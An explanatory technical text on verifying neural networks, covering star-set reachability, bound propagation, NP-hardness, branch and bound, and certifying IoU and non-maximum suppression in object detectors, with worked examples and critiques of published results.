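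Because the slopes can be chosen, α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search. Ladner and colleagues report that it adjusts the bounds of the hidden and final layers together. The computation avoids linear programs and consists mostly of matrix operations, which suit graphics processors.

The result is a pair of linear functions of the input that bound the output from below and above over C. They do not describe the full set of outputs that can occur together, so checking a different combination of outputs requires a new backward pass. A verifier that has computed a star can check further properties on the same star.

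### Checking the output against the unsafe region

A verifier proves a property by showing that no reachable output lies in the unsafe region, where the property fails. If linear inequalities Hx ≤ g describe this region, then the part of an output star inside it is again a star, with the added constraint

(HV)α ≤ g − Hc

where V is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The output breaks the property only if some α satisfies all the old constraints and the new one. A linear program decides whether such an α exists. If none exists for any of the stars that make up the reachable set, the verifier has proved the property.

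The number of linear programs per star depends on how the property is defined. A classifier with ten classes fails if any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the correct one, so the verifier solves nine programs per star. A detector with 845 candidates reports no confident box only when all 845 confidences are too low at once, so the verifier solves a single program with 845 added inequalities.

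A star also keeps the relationship between candidates' scores, which separate ranges discard. Suppose a box needs a raw score of at least 0, and candidates A and B have raw scores of α and −α, with α between −1 and 1. Either score can be negative, but no value of α makes both negative, so the linear program finds no case in which both candidates are rejected. The method handles only linear conditions, so it can check confidence thresholds but not IoU thresholds.

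If the program finds a solution, the conclusion depends on the kind of star. In an exact star, every solution corresponds to a real input. The original weights α still determine the input image, so the verifier can read a counterexample directly from the solution. In the star-set study, the exact reachable set of one ACAS Xu network, for a property that fails, consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe region. Those 60 together describe every counterexample in the input set.

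An approximate star can include outputs that the network never produces, and these may be the only ones in the unsafe region. In the worked example, maximising y over the approximate star gives y = 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but running the network on that input gives y = 2. This input is therefore not a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but a real one could lie elsewhere, so the result is "unknown". Running the network on the suggested input is still worthwhile because it can refute a property, as this input would for y ≤ 1.8.

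In the ImageStar study, Tran and colleagues took a photograph of a bell pepper and an adversarial change that fools VGG19, a large image classifier, and examined a very short range of images close to the full change. At 98% of the change, the approximate method returned "unknown". The exact method showed that the failure was real by finding an image in the set that the network labels "strawberry".

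### Why exact analysis can need exponentially many sets

Each unstable ReLU can split every existing star in two, so a network with N ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ stars. The actual number is often far smaller because stable neurons cause no splits and many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur for any input in the set. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and could in theory produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ stars, but the reachable set mentioned above had 421.

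Large perturbation sets make more neurons unstable, which brings the number closer to the maximum. The ImageStar study concludes that the size of the input set matters more than any other factor, and that existing methods can handle large networks only when this set is small. Over-approximation can still require a lot of memory. If 100 neurons in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 are unstable, the single approximate ImageStar that enters the next layer takes about 2.4 gigabytes.

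Some networks do produce the maximum number of stars. Suppose a network takes n inputs between −1 and 1, applies a separate ReLU to each, and adds up the outputs. Every combination of positive and negative inputs is possible, so the exact method needs 2ⁿ stars. Yet intervals are enough to prove that the sum is at most n, because each ReLU outputs at most 1. A property can therefore be easy to prove with another method even when the exact method needs exponentially many stars.

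### What the NP-completeness result says

Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies other given linear constraints. This result applies to the problem itself, whatever method is used to solve it. It means that a proposed answer of "yes" is easy to check, and that a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems.

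Their proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can equal n only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

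A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the original proof does not exclude these correctly. It adds a small ReLU circuit meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but the published condition also allows 0.5. If every input is 0.5, each clause has a sum of 1.5 and so a result of 1, even when the formula has no solution. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) identify and repair problems in this step and in the argument that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, so the theorem still holds. That argument had assumed without proof that the counterexample's numbers need not be extremely long.

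Simplifying the network does not necessarily make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the network can have many layers. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and the cases of two and three are open. Restricting the perturbation to one free number, as in a change of brightness, therefore does not make verification easy in the worst case.

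The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that a given detector is hard to verify, or that verification time must double with every added neuron. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without any ReLUs, verification is a single linear program. The theorem also does not rule out incomplete methods such as intervals and zonotopes, which always finish quickly but sometimes answer "unknown".

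*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness questions, which ask about all inputs, are co-NP-complete. A counterexample gives a short, easily checked proof that the answer to such a question is "no", but there is no known kind of short proof that works for every "yes".

Networks built from 3-SAT formulas also make useful tests for verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 96 benchmark problems made this way.

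### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines enclosures that are quick to compute with exact splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole set and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, computes a new bound for each part, and continues only with the unsettled parts. It can stop and report "refuted" as soon as it finds a real counterexample.

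In the example, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3 at first, which is not enough. The verifier splits on the first ReLU:

- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and the triangle for the second gives y ≤ 2. This part is finished.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂, and the bound is still 3. The verifier also splits this part on the second ReLU, after which both halves have an exact maximum of 2.

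The proof needs three final parts, one fewer than the exact method. The difference is small here, but in a large network a single successful bound near the start can avoid a vast number of later splits. In the worst case, no bound succeeds early and the verifier splits on every unstable neuron.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Dividing x₁ into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] narrows the ranges of both ReLUs, and the triangle bounds for y fall to 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. This also proves the property with three parts. The tighter property y ≤ 2 is true, but splitting the inputs can never prove it. Even a very small box containing the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 leaves the second ReLU unstable, so the box's bound on y stays slightly above 2. Splitting on neurons always finishes because each ReLU needs at most one split along any path.

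Input splitting works best with few inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the zonotope-based tool PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, which also uses zonotopes, splits both inputs and ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation. Its β-CROWN component accounts for the constraints from each split when it computes bounds, so the verifier does not have to solve a linear program for every part.

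*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, fits the same pattern. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and lets these values temporarily violate some ReLU equations. It repairs the violations one at a time and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs have failed to settle it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts this with a plain search through the cases, which may call the simplex method once for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Delaying the splits often avoids most of these calls, though the worst case remains exponential.

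The NNV tool moves from fast to exact methods in a simpler way. In the competition, it first searched for a counterexample by running the network on samples. If that failed, it analysed the input set with relaxed stars, then with approximate stars and finally, where possible, with exact stars. Each stage starts again with the whole input set, whereas branch and bound does further computation only on the parts where the faster bound was too loose.

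## Bounding the overlap between predicted and true box

Linear programs cannot check an IoU threshold, because IoU multiplies and divides the network's outputs. The predicted box is [z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃], where z₀ and z₂ are the left and right edges and z₁ and z₃ are the lower and upper edges. Its area is (z₂ − z₀)(z₃ − z₁), and both factors change with the image.

Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and the prediction is a square of side s with the same centre. The IoU is s²/100 for s up to 10 and 100/s² for larger s. Both formulas are curved everywhere, so a verifier cannot make IoU linear by splitting the problem into regions, as it can for a ReLU.

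Two groups published ways around this in 2024. Cohen and colleagues leave the network unchanged, compute a range for each of the four box coordinates, and use those to calculate the range of IoU. Elboher and colleagues add layers to the network that test whether IoU exceeds τ, then run an existing verifier on the extended network.

### Bounding IoU one operation at a time

The first step of Cohen and colleagues' method can use any verifier that returns lower and upper bounds for each coordinate. The simplest version of the second step replaces every operation in the IoU formula with its interval counterpart. For example, [a, b] − [c, d] becomes [a − d, b − c], and for positive numbers [a, b] / [c, d] becomes [a/d, b/c].

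In one example, the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10], and the verifier finds that z₀ and z₁ lie in [0, 2] and that z₂ and z₃ lie in [9, 11].

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted width or height | 9 − 2 = 7 | 11 − 0 = 11 |
| Predicted area | 49 | 121 |
| Width or height of the overlap | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Intersection | 49 | 100 |
| Union (100 + predicted area − intersection) | 100 + 49 − 100 = 49 | 100 + 121 − 49 = 172 |
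| IoU | 49/172 = 0.28 | 100/49 = 2.04 |

The upper bound of 2.04 is impossible because IoU cannot exceed 1, and the lower bound of 0.28 is also unattainable. The lower bound takes its intersection from the smallest possible box, [2, 2, 9, 9], and its predicted area from the largest, [0, 0, 11, 11], but no single box has both. Interval arithmetic lets a coordinate take different values in different parts of the formula. Rossetti (2026), in *VerifIoU*, a commentary on this line of work, calls this weakness by its standard name, the dependency problem. *COMMIT* (2024), which certifies systems that combine several sensors, also divides a lower bound on the intersection by an upper bound on the union, but for three-dimensional boxes.

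### The exact minimum

Cohen and colleagues' main result is that the lowest and highest IoU over such ranges are easy to find exactly, because IoU falls whenever one edge of the predicted box moves away from the corresponding true edge while the other three stay fixed.

If the predicted box's left edge is already to the left of the true box's left edge, moving it further left enlarges the union but leaves the intersection unchanged, so IoU falls.

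If the predicted box's left edge is to the right of the true edge, moving it further right by a small distance d shrinks the intersection but may also shrink the union, so the effect on IoU is less obvious. Let the overlap have width w and height h, and let the predicted box have height H. The intersection loses area dh, a fraction d/w of its total, and the union loses d(H − h). IoU falls if the union loses the smaller fraction, that is, if w(H − h) is less than the area of the union. This is always true, because w(H − h) is the area of the parts of the predicted box directly above and below the overlap, which are only part of the union. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) corrects misprints in the published derivatives, but the corrections do not change this result.

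With the other coordinates fixed, IoU rises as a coordinate increases to its true value and falls after it, so the minimum over an interval is at one of the two ends. Applying this to each coordinate leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check for the minimum, one for each choice of ends. The maximum occurs when each coordinate is at its true value, or as close to it as the range allows.

In the example, the worst of the 16 boxes is [2, 2, 9, 9]. It lies inside the true box and covers 49 of its 100 square pixels, so the exact minimum IoU is 0.49. The box built only from lower ends, [0, 0, 9, 9], has an IoU of 0.81, and the one built only from upper ends, [2, 2, 11, 11], has an IoU of 0.55. A tool that checked just these two instead of all the combinations would report a false lower bound of 0.55.

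At τ = 0.4, the exact bound is high enough to prove that the object stays detected, but the operation-by-operation bound is not. At τ = 0.5, neither is high enough, though the exact bound falls just short. If a slightly better analysis of the network narrowed the range of z₀ and z₁ to [0, 1.9], the exact bound would rise to 0.504, while the operation-by-operation bound would still be only 0.30.

If the ranges for the left and right edges meet, the box can have zero width, so the lower bound on the overlap is 0. This happens most easily with small objects. For a box 8 pixels wide, an uncertainty of ±4 pixels in each edge is enough.

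### Exact for the ranges, not for the network

The minimum of 0.49 is exact for four coordinates that vary independently, and a network's coordinates may not. Suppose the perturbation only slides a 9 × 9 box along a diagonal, so that the prediction is

[1 + t, 1 + t, 10 + t, 10 + t], with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1

The coordinate ranges are the same as before, [0, 2] and [9, 11], but the box always has a width of 9, so the 7 × 7 box that gave the minimum IoU of 0.49 never occurs. The lowest IoU is now 0.55, at t = 1, where the intersection is 8 × 8 = 64 and the union is 100 + 81 − 64 = 117. The object is therefore always detected at τ = 0.5. A verifier that keeps only the four separate coordinate ranges must still answer "unknown", because those ranges allow the 7 × 7 box.

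Star sets and linear bounds preserve some of the dependencies between box coordinates, but the method discards them when it goes from the network's output to IoU.

### How many images the bounds certified

Cohen and colleagues tested both IoU bounds on their two small networks. One locates a handwritten digit in a 90 × 90 image and has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other locates a runway in a 256 × 256 colour image and has three of each. They used 40 images for each task. The runway images came from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection, and were synthetic views of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away.

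They combined each IoU bound with three ways of bounding the network. The first used plain intervals, the second used CROWN's linear bounds throughout, and the third, CROWN-IBP, used intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. With plain intervals, neither IoU bound certified a single image. For independent noise on every pixel value, the other pairings certified these percentages of images at τ = 0.5:

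| Network bound | IoU bound | Digits, ε = 0.0002 | Digits, ε = 0.0004 | Digits, ε = 0.0006 | Runways, ε = 0.0004 | Runways, ε = 0.0006 | Runways, ε = 0.0008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN-IBP | By operation | 76.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | By operation | 97.4 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | Exact | 100 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | Exact | 100 | 66.6 | 7.7 | 97.2 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

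The runway results at ε = 0.0004 show that the network bound and the IoU bound both have to be tight. The best pairing certified 97.2% of the images. The share fell to 25.0% with the weaker IoU bound, 8.3% with the weaker network bound, and zero with both. The samples are small, so a single image accounts for almost 3 percentage points. All of these noise levels are below a quarter of a grey level.

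Brightness changes were much easier to certify than noise. With CROWN and the exact bound, 66.7% of the runway images passed at a brightness change of 0.008, ten times the noise level at which 27.8% passed. A brightness change has one free parameter, while noise on a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608. Results from the two IoU bounds differed most for contrast changes on the digit images. At a contrast parameter of 0.001, CROWN certified 88.6% of the images with the exact bound and 8.6% with the operation-by-operation bound. The exact bound takes longer to compute, but that time is negligible compared with the time needed to bound the network.

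Cohen and colleagues also followed one simulated approach to the runway under a brightness change of 0.002. The lower bound on IoU fell as low as 0.34 on some images, and they conclude that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. This is plausible, since the true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels, and in a 10 × 7 box a sideways error of less than 4 pixels is enough to push IoU below 0.5. However, a low lower bound is not a counterexample, because the real minimum could be well above 0.34 and the method never produces an image on which the detector fails.

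In their last experiment, Cohen and colleagues consider a landing system with two networks. The first finds the runway, and the second locates the runway's corners in the cropped image so that the system can work out the aircraft's position. The first network tolerated noise of 0.0002 on every tested image. An earlier study by another group had verified a corner-finding network, but only up to noise of 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller number as the limit for the whole system and call the combination naive. The combination also leaves a gap because a certified IoU of 0.5 allows the first network to crop away half the runway, and the proof for the second network would have to cover that crop too.

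### Adding the threshold test to the network

Elboher and colleagues avoid the division by rearranging the condition. If I is the intersection and U the union, then U is positive, so

IoU > τ exactly when I − τU > 0

Extra layers after the network's normal output compute I and U, and a final layer computes d = I − τU. The verifier then only has to prove that one output, d, is always positive, a kind of property that tools for classifiers already handle.

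Most of this calculation suits a piecewise-linear network. The overlap's width is

max(0, min(z₂, g₂) − max(z₀, g₀))

where g₀ and g₂ are the true left and right edges. ReLUs can compute every part of it, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and the height works the same way.

Computing the box areas makes the extended network no longer piecewise linear, so splitting stars at ReLUs does not give its exact reachable set. I is the overlap's width times its height, and the predicted area is the predicted width times the predicted height. In both products, the two factors depend on the image. Elboher and colleagues call the rearranged condition linear and describe the encoding as using only subtraction and multiplication by known constants. This is true of the last step, which multiplies U by the constant τ, but not of the area calculations.

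A verifier can enclose a product much as it encloses a ReLU. If w and h both lie in [7, 11], then (w − 7)(h − 7) ≥ 0 and (w − 7)(11 − h) ≥ 0, and multiplying these out gives

7w + 7h − 49 ≤ wh ≤ 11w + 7h − 77

At w = h = 9 the true product is 81, and the two linear bounds allow anything from 77 to 85. If the verifier narrows both ranges to [8, 10], the bounds allow 80 to 82. Further splitting reduces the error but never removes it, so branch and bound is no longer guaranteed to finish after splitting every ReLU. Elboher and colleagues' proof that their method is complete assumes a verifier that is complete for the extended network, which is a stronger assumption than completeness for ReLU networks.

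Removing the division does not by itself tighten anything. In the example with independent coordinates, interval arithmetic at τ = 0.5 gives d a lower bound of 49 − 0.5 × 172 = −37, although the true minimum is 49 − 0.5 × 100 = −1. The benefit is that the verifier can track the coordinates' dependence on the image through the added layers. For the sliding 9 × 9 box, linear bounds in t show that the predicted width is always (10 + t) − (1 + t) = 9 and that the overlap is at least 8 pixels in each direction. The predicted area is then 81 and the intersection at least 64. Since U = 181 − I,

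d = 1.5 × I − 0.5 × 181 ≥ 96 − 90.5 = 5.5

This proves the property that the four separate ranges could not.

A single lower bound on IoU proves the property for every threshold below it, whereas the added layers use τ as a fixed weight, so each new threshold needs a new verification run. At τ = 0.6, the sliding box at t = 1 gives d = 64 − 0.6 × 117 = −6.2, so the property now fails. Elboher and colleagues repeated their tests at τ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on digits and traffic signs. On both datasets, each increase in τ produced more counterexamples and fewer proofs, as in the traffic-sign figures given earlier.

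### Experiments with the added layers

The networks followed the architecture of Cohen and colleagues, with a second output for the class where there was more than one. Elboher and colleagues trained three of them:

| Task | Classes | Mean IoU on unperturbed images | Class accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 10 | 0.86 | 98.4% |
| Runways | 1 | 0.52 | – |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0.73 | 83.2% |

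The traffic sign images came from a German benchmark and were 64 × 64 pixels. For each task, the verifier α,β-CROWN was run on the first 100 images at 17 noise levels, giving 1,700 queries.

For properties that involve both place and class, the tool starts with the methods that need the least computation. It attacks the class and then the box, and stops if either attack finds a counterexample. If both fail, it tries to prove each property with a fast incomplete method. It starts the complete search only after that, with time limits that double on each round.

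At the five largest and five smallest noise levels, refuting a property took 0.005 seconds on average and proving one took 0.011 seconds. These averages exclude the queries that ran past five minutes, less than 12% of the total. These short times suggest that the attack or the fast incomplete method settled most queries at these levels, and that the complete search rarely decided the result. Queries are harder at intermediate noise levels, where the noise is too strong for a quick proof but too weak for an easy attack.

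### Comparing the two approaches

The digit comparison between Elboher and colleagues' complete method and the best interval method, mentioned earlier, was part of a larger test that also covered runways:

| Method | Digits proved | Digits refuted | Digits undecided | Runways proved | Runways refuted | Runways undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By operation | 102 | 0 | 578 | 61 | 0 | 659 |
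| Exact | 182 | 0 | 498 | 90 | 0 | 630 |
| CROWN-IBP, by operation | 207 | 0 | 473 | 235 | 0 | 485 |
| CROWN-IBP, exact | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Added layers | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

The runway figures for the added layers contain an error. Elboher and colleagues write that the method solved 434 runway queries, but the two entries for solved queries, 135 and 259, add up to 394. Every other runway row adds up to 720 queries, while this one adds up to 680. If the missing 40 belong under "proved" or "refuted", the total of 434 is right and one of the two entries is 40 too low.

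The runway results show the same pattern as the digit results, with more queries settled but fewer properties proved. Both methods are sound, so any property that either one proves is true. At least 57 of the 257 digit queries that the added layers left undecided were therefore true properties that a method taking about a hundredth of a second could prove. Brückner and colleagues attribute the missed proofs to loose bounds for operations such as max and min in the added layers.

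The comparison also omits the strongest form of the interval method, CROWN with the exact IoU bound. Elboher and colleagues write that this setting did not support their noise levels. In the original runway tests at ε = 0.0004, it certified 97.2% of the images and CROWN-IBP only 8.3%, so the omission could have a large effect on the comparison.

The advantage in refuted properties also needs qualifying. Interval bounds alone do not find counterexamples, but an engineer can run an attack first, as α,β-CROWN does. If its attack found all 240 of the digit counterexamples (Elboher and colleagues do not give a breakdown), then that attack followed by the best interval method would have settled 240 + 240 = 480 of the 680 queries, compared with 423 for the added layers. For runways, the same combination would have settled 522, compared with at most 434 for the added layers.

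The added layers were slower, averaging 2.7 seconds per digit query and 1.6 seconds per runway query. These averages must leave out most of the undecided queries or include searches that stopped early. If all 257 undecided digit queries had run for five minutes, the digit average would have been over 100 seconds.

### Centre and size instead of edges

Both 2024 methods assume a network that directly outputs the edges or the corner and size of one box. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) and some YOLO versions, including YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, start instead from preset boxes called anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs two offsets that move the centre and two that scale the width and height, usually through a nonlinear function such as an exponential or a sigmoid.

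Brückner and colleagues, at the company Safe Intelligence and Imperial College London, adapted the interval approach to these detectors. Each of the curved functions increases with its offset, so a range for the offset gives an exact range for the centre or size, and the verifier does not have to enclose the curve. Their method then finds the lowest IoU within the ranges for centre and size, without first converting them to separate ranges for the edges.

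The centre of the sliding 9 × 9 box lies between 4.5 and 6.5 in each direction, and the box's width and height are always 9. Converting these to edges again gives [0, 2] and [9, 11], and a minimum overlap of 0.49. Computing the overlap directly from the centre and size gives the true minimum of 0.55, which proves detection at τ = 0.5.

The tool has to check more than 16 boxes, because changing the centre moves two edges at once, and IoU can start or stop falling when one of them crosses an edge of the true box. In each direction there are 13 candidates for the pair of edges: the four corners of the permitted region, eight points where its boundary can cross a true edge, and the true pair itself. Combining the two directions gives 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. The tool discards those that violate the limits and computes the IoU of the rest.

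Brückner and colleagues also account for changes in which box scores highest within the perturbation set. If box 1 has a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and box 2 a score between 0.7 and 0.8, either could come first. Their tool keeps every box whose highest possible score is at least the best guaranteed score, here 0.7, and reports the detector robust only if all of these boxes have the right class and a high enough IoU.

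To measure the gain, they put Cohen and colleagues' exact bound into the same tool and ran both bounds on 50 runway images with an SSD network. The new IoU ranges were more than 50% narrower. Yet at a brightness change of 0.02, the total number of branches fell only from 378 to 370, and the average time per image was 114 seconds with either bound. Over all their settings on SSD and YOLOv2, the new bound was between 5% slower and 5% faster. They explain that a tighter bound saves branches but takes longer to compute. Judging by the branch counts, another reason may be that the 50% figure covers all of a detector's boxes, including those that are never candidates for the top score and so do not affect the answer.

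Branching also makes the choice of IoU bound less important, because each split narrows the coordinate ranges and the various bounds move closer together as the ranges shrink. When Cohen and colleagues analysed each perturbation set without splitting it, a better IoU bound raised the share of certified images by as much as 80 percentage points.

Other groups have extended the 2024 work. Brückner and colleagues cite two verifiers from 2025, both tested on simplified networks. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza apply ImageStars to detectors, and Nirala and Sarkar verify runway detection with YOLO. Rossetti proposes bounds for perturbations that move the object. The predicted and true boxes would depend on the same parameter, and the verifier would have to track them together, because separate ranges would let one box move without the other. Rotation is even harder because a rotated runway no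 longer fills an upright box, and Rossetti suggests replacing the true box with a polygon.

Brückner and colleagues' proofs still cover only images with one object, and they assume that the detector returns only its top-scoring box. Liu and colleagues' probabilistic method has neither restriction.

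## Removing duplicate boxes: non-maximum suppression

A detector usually places several candidate boxes around each object, and the methods described so far bound the position of one of them. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then decides whether that box reaches the user. It runs separately for each class:

1. Drop every candidate whose confidence is below a minimum, ι.
2. Sort the remaining candidates by confidence.
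3. Keep the candidate at the top, and discard every other candidate whose IoU with it reaches a limit, η.
4. Repeat step 3 on the candidates that are left, until there are none.

Liu and colleagues use ι = 0.25 and η = 0.45, and *FeatureNMS* (2020) gives 0.5 as a common choice for η. The idea is that boxes with a large overlap probably show the same object. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, call the algorithm "suspiciously simple" and point out that any fixed overlap limit is a compromise. A low limit can merge two pedestrians standing close together, while a high one leaves duplicates.

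### How a small change in score can lose an object

Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and the network outputs two candidates of the right class:

| Candidate | Coordinates | IoU with the true box | IoU with the other candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | [0, 0, 10, 8] | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | [0, 0, 10, 4] | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If A has a confidence of 0.70 and B has 0.69, NMS keeps A and discards B. If a slight change to the image raises B's confidence to 0.71, NMS instead keeps B, which has an IoU of 0.4, and discards A. At τ = 0.5 the detector then misses the object, although neither box has moved and A's confidence is still 0.70.

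With η = 0.5, the two candidates overlap by exactly the limit, so the result depends on whether the code discards a box at the limit. The version in *FeatureNMS* does. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks against NMS, describes a version that discards only boxes beyond the limit. That version would keep both A and B, so the object would still be detected.

This jump makes NMS hard for set-based methods. A ReLU is continuous, so a narrow range of inputs gives a narrow range of outputs, and a small triangle encloses them. But in this example, the IoU of the surviving box falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the scores cross. A convex set that covers both sides of the crossing must contain both values and everything between them, no matter how narrow the range of scores is.

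A verifier could split a star set where two boxes have equal scores, because that condition is linear. But the 845 candidates of the competition's YOLO network form 356,590 pairs, and the overlap tests between boxes whose coordinates vary are not linear. A star also cannot represent the final list of boxes, because all its points have the same number of coordinates. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that the number of boxes after NMS varies.

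### Describing the result instead of the procedure

Liu and colleagues avoid following the sort step by step. They describe the final list by three rules:

- Confidence: every box in the list has a confidence of at least ι.
- Suppression: if a candidate with a confidence of at least ι is missing from the list, the list contains a box of the same class that has at least the same confidence and an IoU of at least η with the missing candidate.
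- Separation: any two boxes of the same class in the list have an IoU below η.

They treat the list that satisfies these rules as unique, which is true only if no scores are tied. If A and B both had a confidence of 0.70, a list with only A and a list with only B would both satisfy the rules. The proof below still holds because it treats a tie as a case that B can win.

Omitting a cap on the number of boxes is more serious. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes conventional post-processing as keeping only a fixed number of top-scoring boxes. Such a cap can delete a box that no other box overlaps, which breaks the suppression rule. For a detector with a cap, the verifier would also have to show that the cap never removes the box the verifier relies on.

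### The safe set

Let Z be a set that contains every output the network can give on the perturbation set, and let G be the true box. Liu and colleagues call candidate i safe if it meets two conditions on every output in Z:

- Candidate i has the right class, a confidence of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with G.
- No other candidate of the right class has at least the confidence of i, an IoU of at least η with i, and an IoU below τ with G.

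A safe candidate is always good, and no bad box can suppress it. Their proposition is that if at least one candidate is safe, the object stays detected on every output in Z.

For any output in Z and a safe candidate i, the proof has two cases. If NMS keeps i, the list contains a good box. If NMS discards i, then by the suppression rule the list contains another box of the same class with at least the same confidence and an IoU of at least η with i. By the condition on rivals, that box has an IoU of at least τ with G, so it is also a good box. The object is therefore detected in both cases.

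The argument relies only on the suppression rule, so it also covers versions of NMS that keep extra boxes. How the verifier obtained Z does not affect the argument. Liu and colleagues estimate Z by sampling, so their overall guarantee is probabilistic, but the NMS step adds no further uncertainty.

If a sound set-based method supplied Z, the same step would complete a certificate for the whole detector. Liu and colleagues used sound bounds in one experiment, but on the small runway network of Cohen and colleagues. That network returns a single box, so NMS has nothing to remove.

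### Computing the threshold

Instead of testing a single τ, the method computes how high τ can go before candidate i stops being safe. This limit is the smaller of two numbers:

- τ₁(i) is the lowest IoU of candidate i with G over all outputs in Z. It is 0 if the candidate can have the wrong class or a confidence below ι.
- τ₂(i) is the lowest IoU with G of any box that can suppress candidate i. It is 1 if no box can.

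The best limit among all the candidates is a lower bound on the IoU that the final list achieves. In the example, the bound depends on whether B's confidence can reach A's:

| Case | Candidate | τ₁ | τ₂ | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A always scores higher | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A always scores higher | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Either can score higher | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either can score higher | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

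If A always scores higher, the bound is 0.8, which proves detection at τ = 0.5. If either can score higher, the bound is 0.4, which is too low to prove detection.

The published pseudocode for this step does not match the formula. The pseudocode compares a candidate only with boxes whose class is uncertain. If A and B both certainly have the right class, it never compares them, so it would give A a limit of 0.8 even when B can overtake it. A program that followed the pseudocode would be unsound.

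Liu and colleagues find the two numbers by writing a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program and passing it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The network's outputs are the variables, and Z limits their values. The quadratic terms come from areas, which are products of widths and heights. The integers are 0-or-1 switches that express the maxima and minima in the overlap formula. For max(0, E), setting the switch to 0 makes the result equal E, and setting it to 1 makes the result 0.

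The program avoids division in the same way as the added layers of Elboher and colleagues, but uses a trial value t in place of τ. The solver minimises the intersection minus t times the union, and a minimum of at least 0 proves that the IoU is at least t.

For A and the true box, the intersection is 80 and the union is 100. Subtracting t times the union from the intersection gives 30 at t = 0.5, 5 at t = 0.75, and −7.5 at t = 0.875, so the IoU lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Halving the interval repeatedly reaches the chosen precision of 0.00001 after 17 trials in total.

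Programs of this kind can take exponential time in the worst case, but each overlap calculation here involves only two boxes. The method also excludes boxes that cannot have the right class or cannot outscore the candidate. The NMS step takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

### Why the condition is sufficient but not necessary

A detector can still detect an object when no candidate is safe. This happens if the example has a third candidate, C = [0, 0, 10, 3], and the confidences are fixed at 0.9 for C, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for A. NMS keeps C first, then discards B, whose IoU with C is 0.75, and keeps A, whose IoU with C is 0.375. The object is therefore detected with an IoU of 0.8.

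Yet the safe set at τ = 0.5 is empty. It excludes B and C because they overlap the true box too little, and it excludes A because one of those boxes, B, could remove it. The condition does not account for C removing B before B can remove A.

The algorithm returns "unsafe" when it finds no safe candidate and cannot refine Z enough to produce one. As the example shows, the detector may still be correct in this case, so "unsafe" here corresponds to what verifiers usually report as "unknown".

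Separate ranges for the scores can also prevent a proof. Suppose a change in brightness moves A's confidence between 0.60 and 0.80 and B's between 0.52 and 0.72, with A always 0.08 ahead. The ranges overlap, so on their own they don't rule out B scoring higher than A. Liu and colleagues start from separate ranges and then cut out regions that the network is unlikely to reach. A star set would preserve the relationship between the scores, and its linear constraints could go directly into the solver. Even then, the condition would require one fixed candidate that is good on every image.

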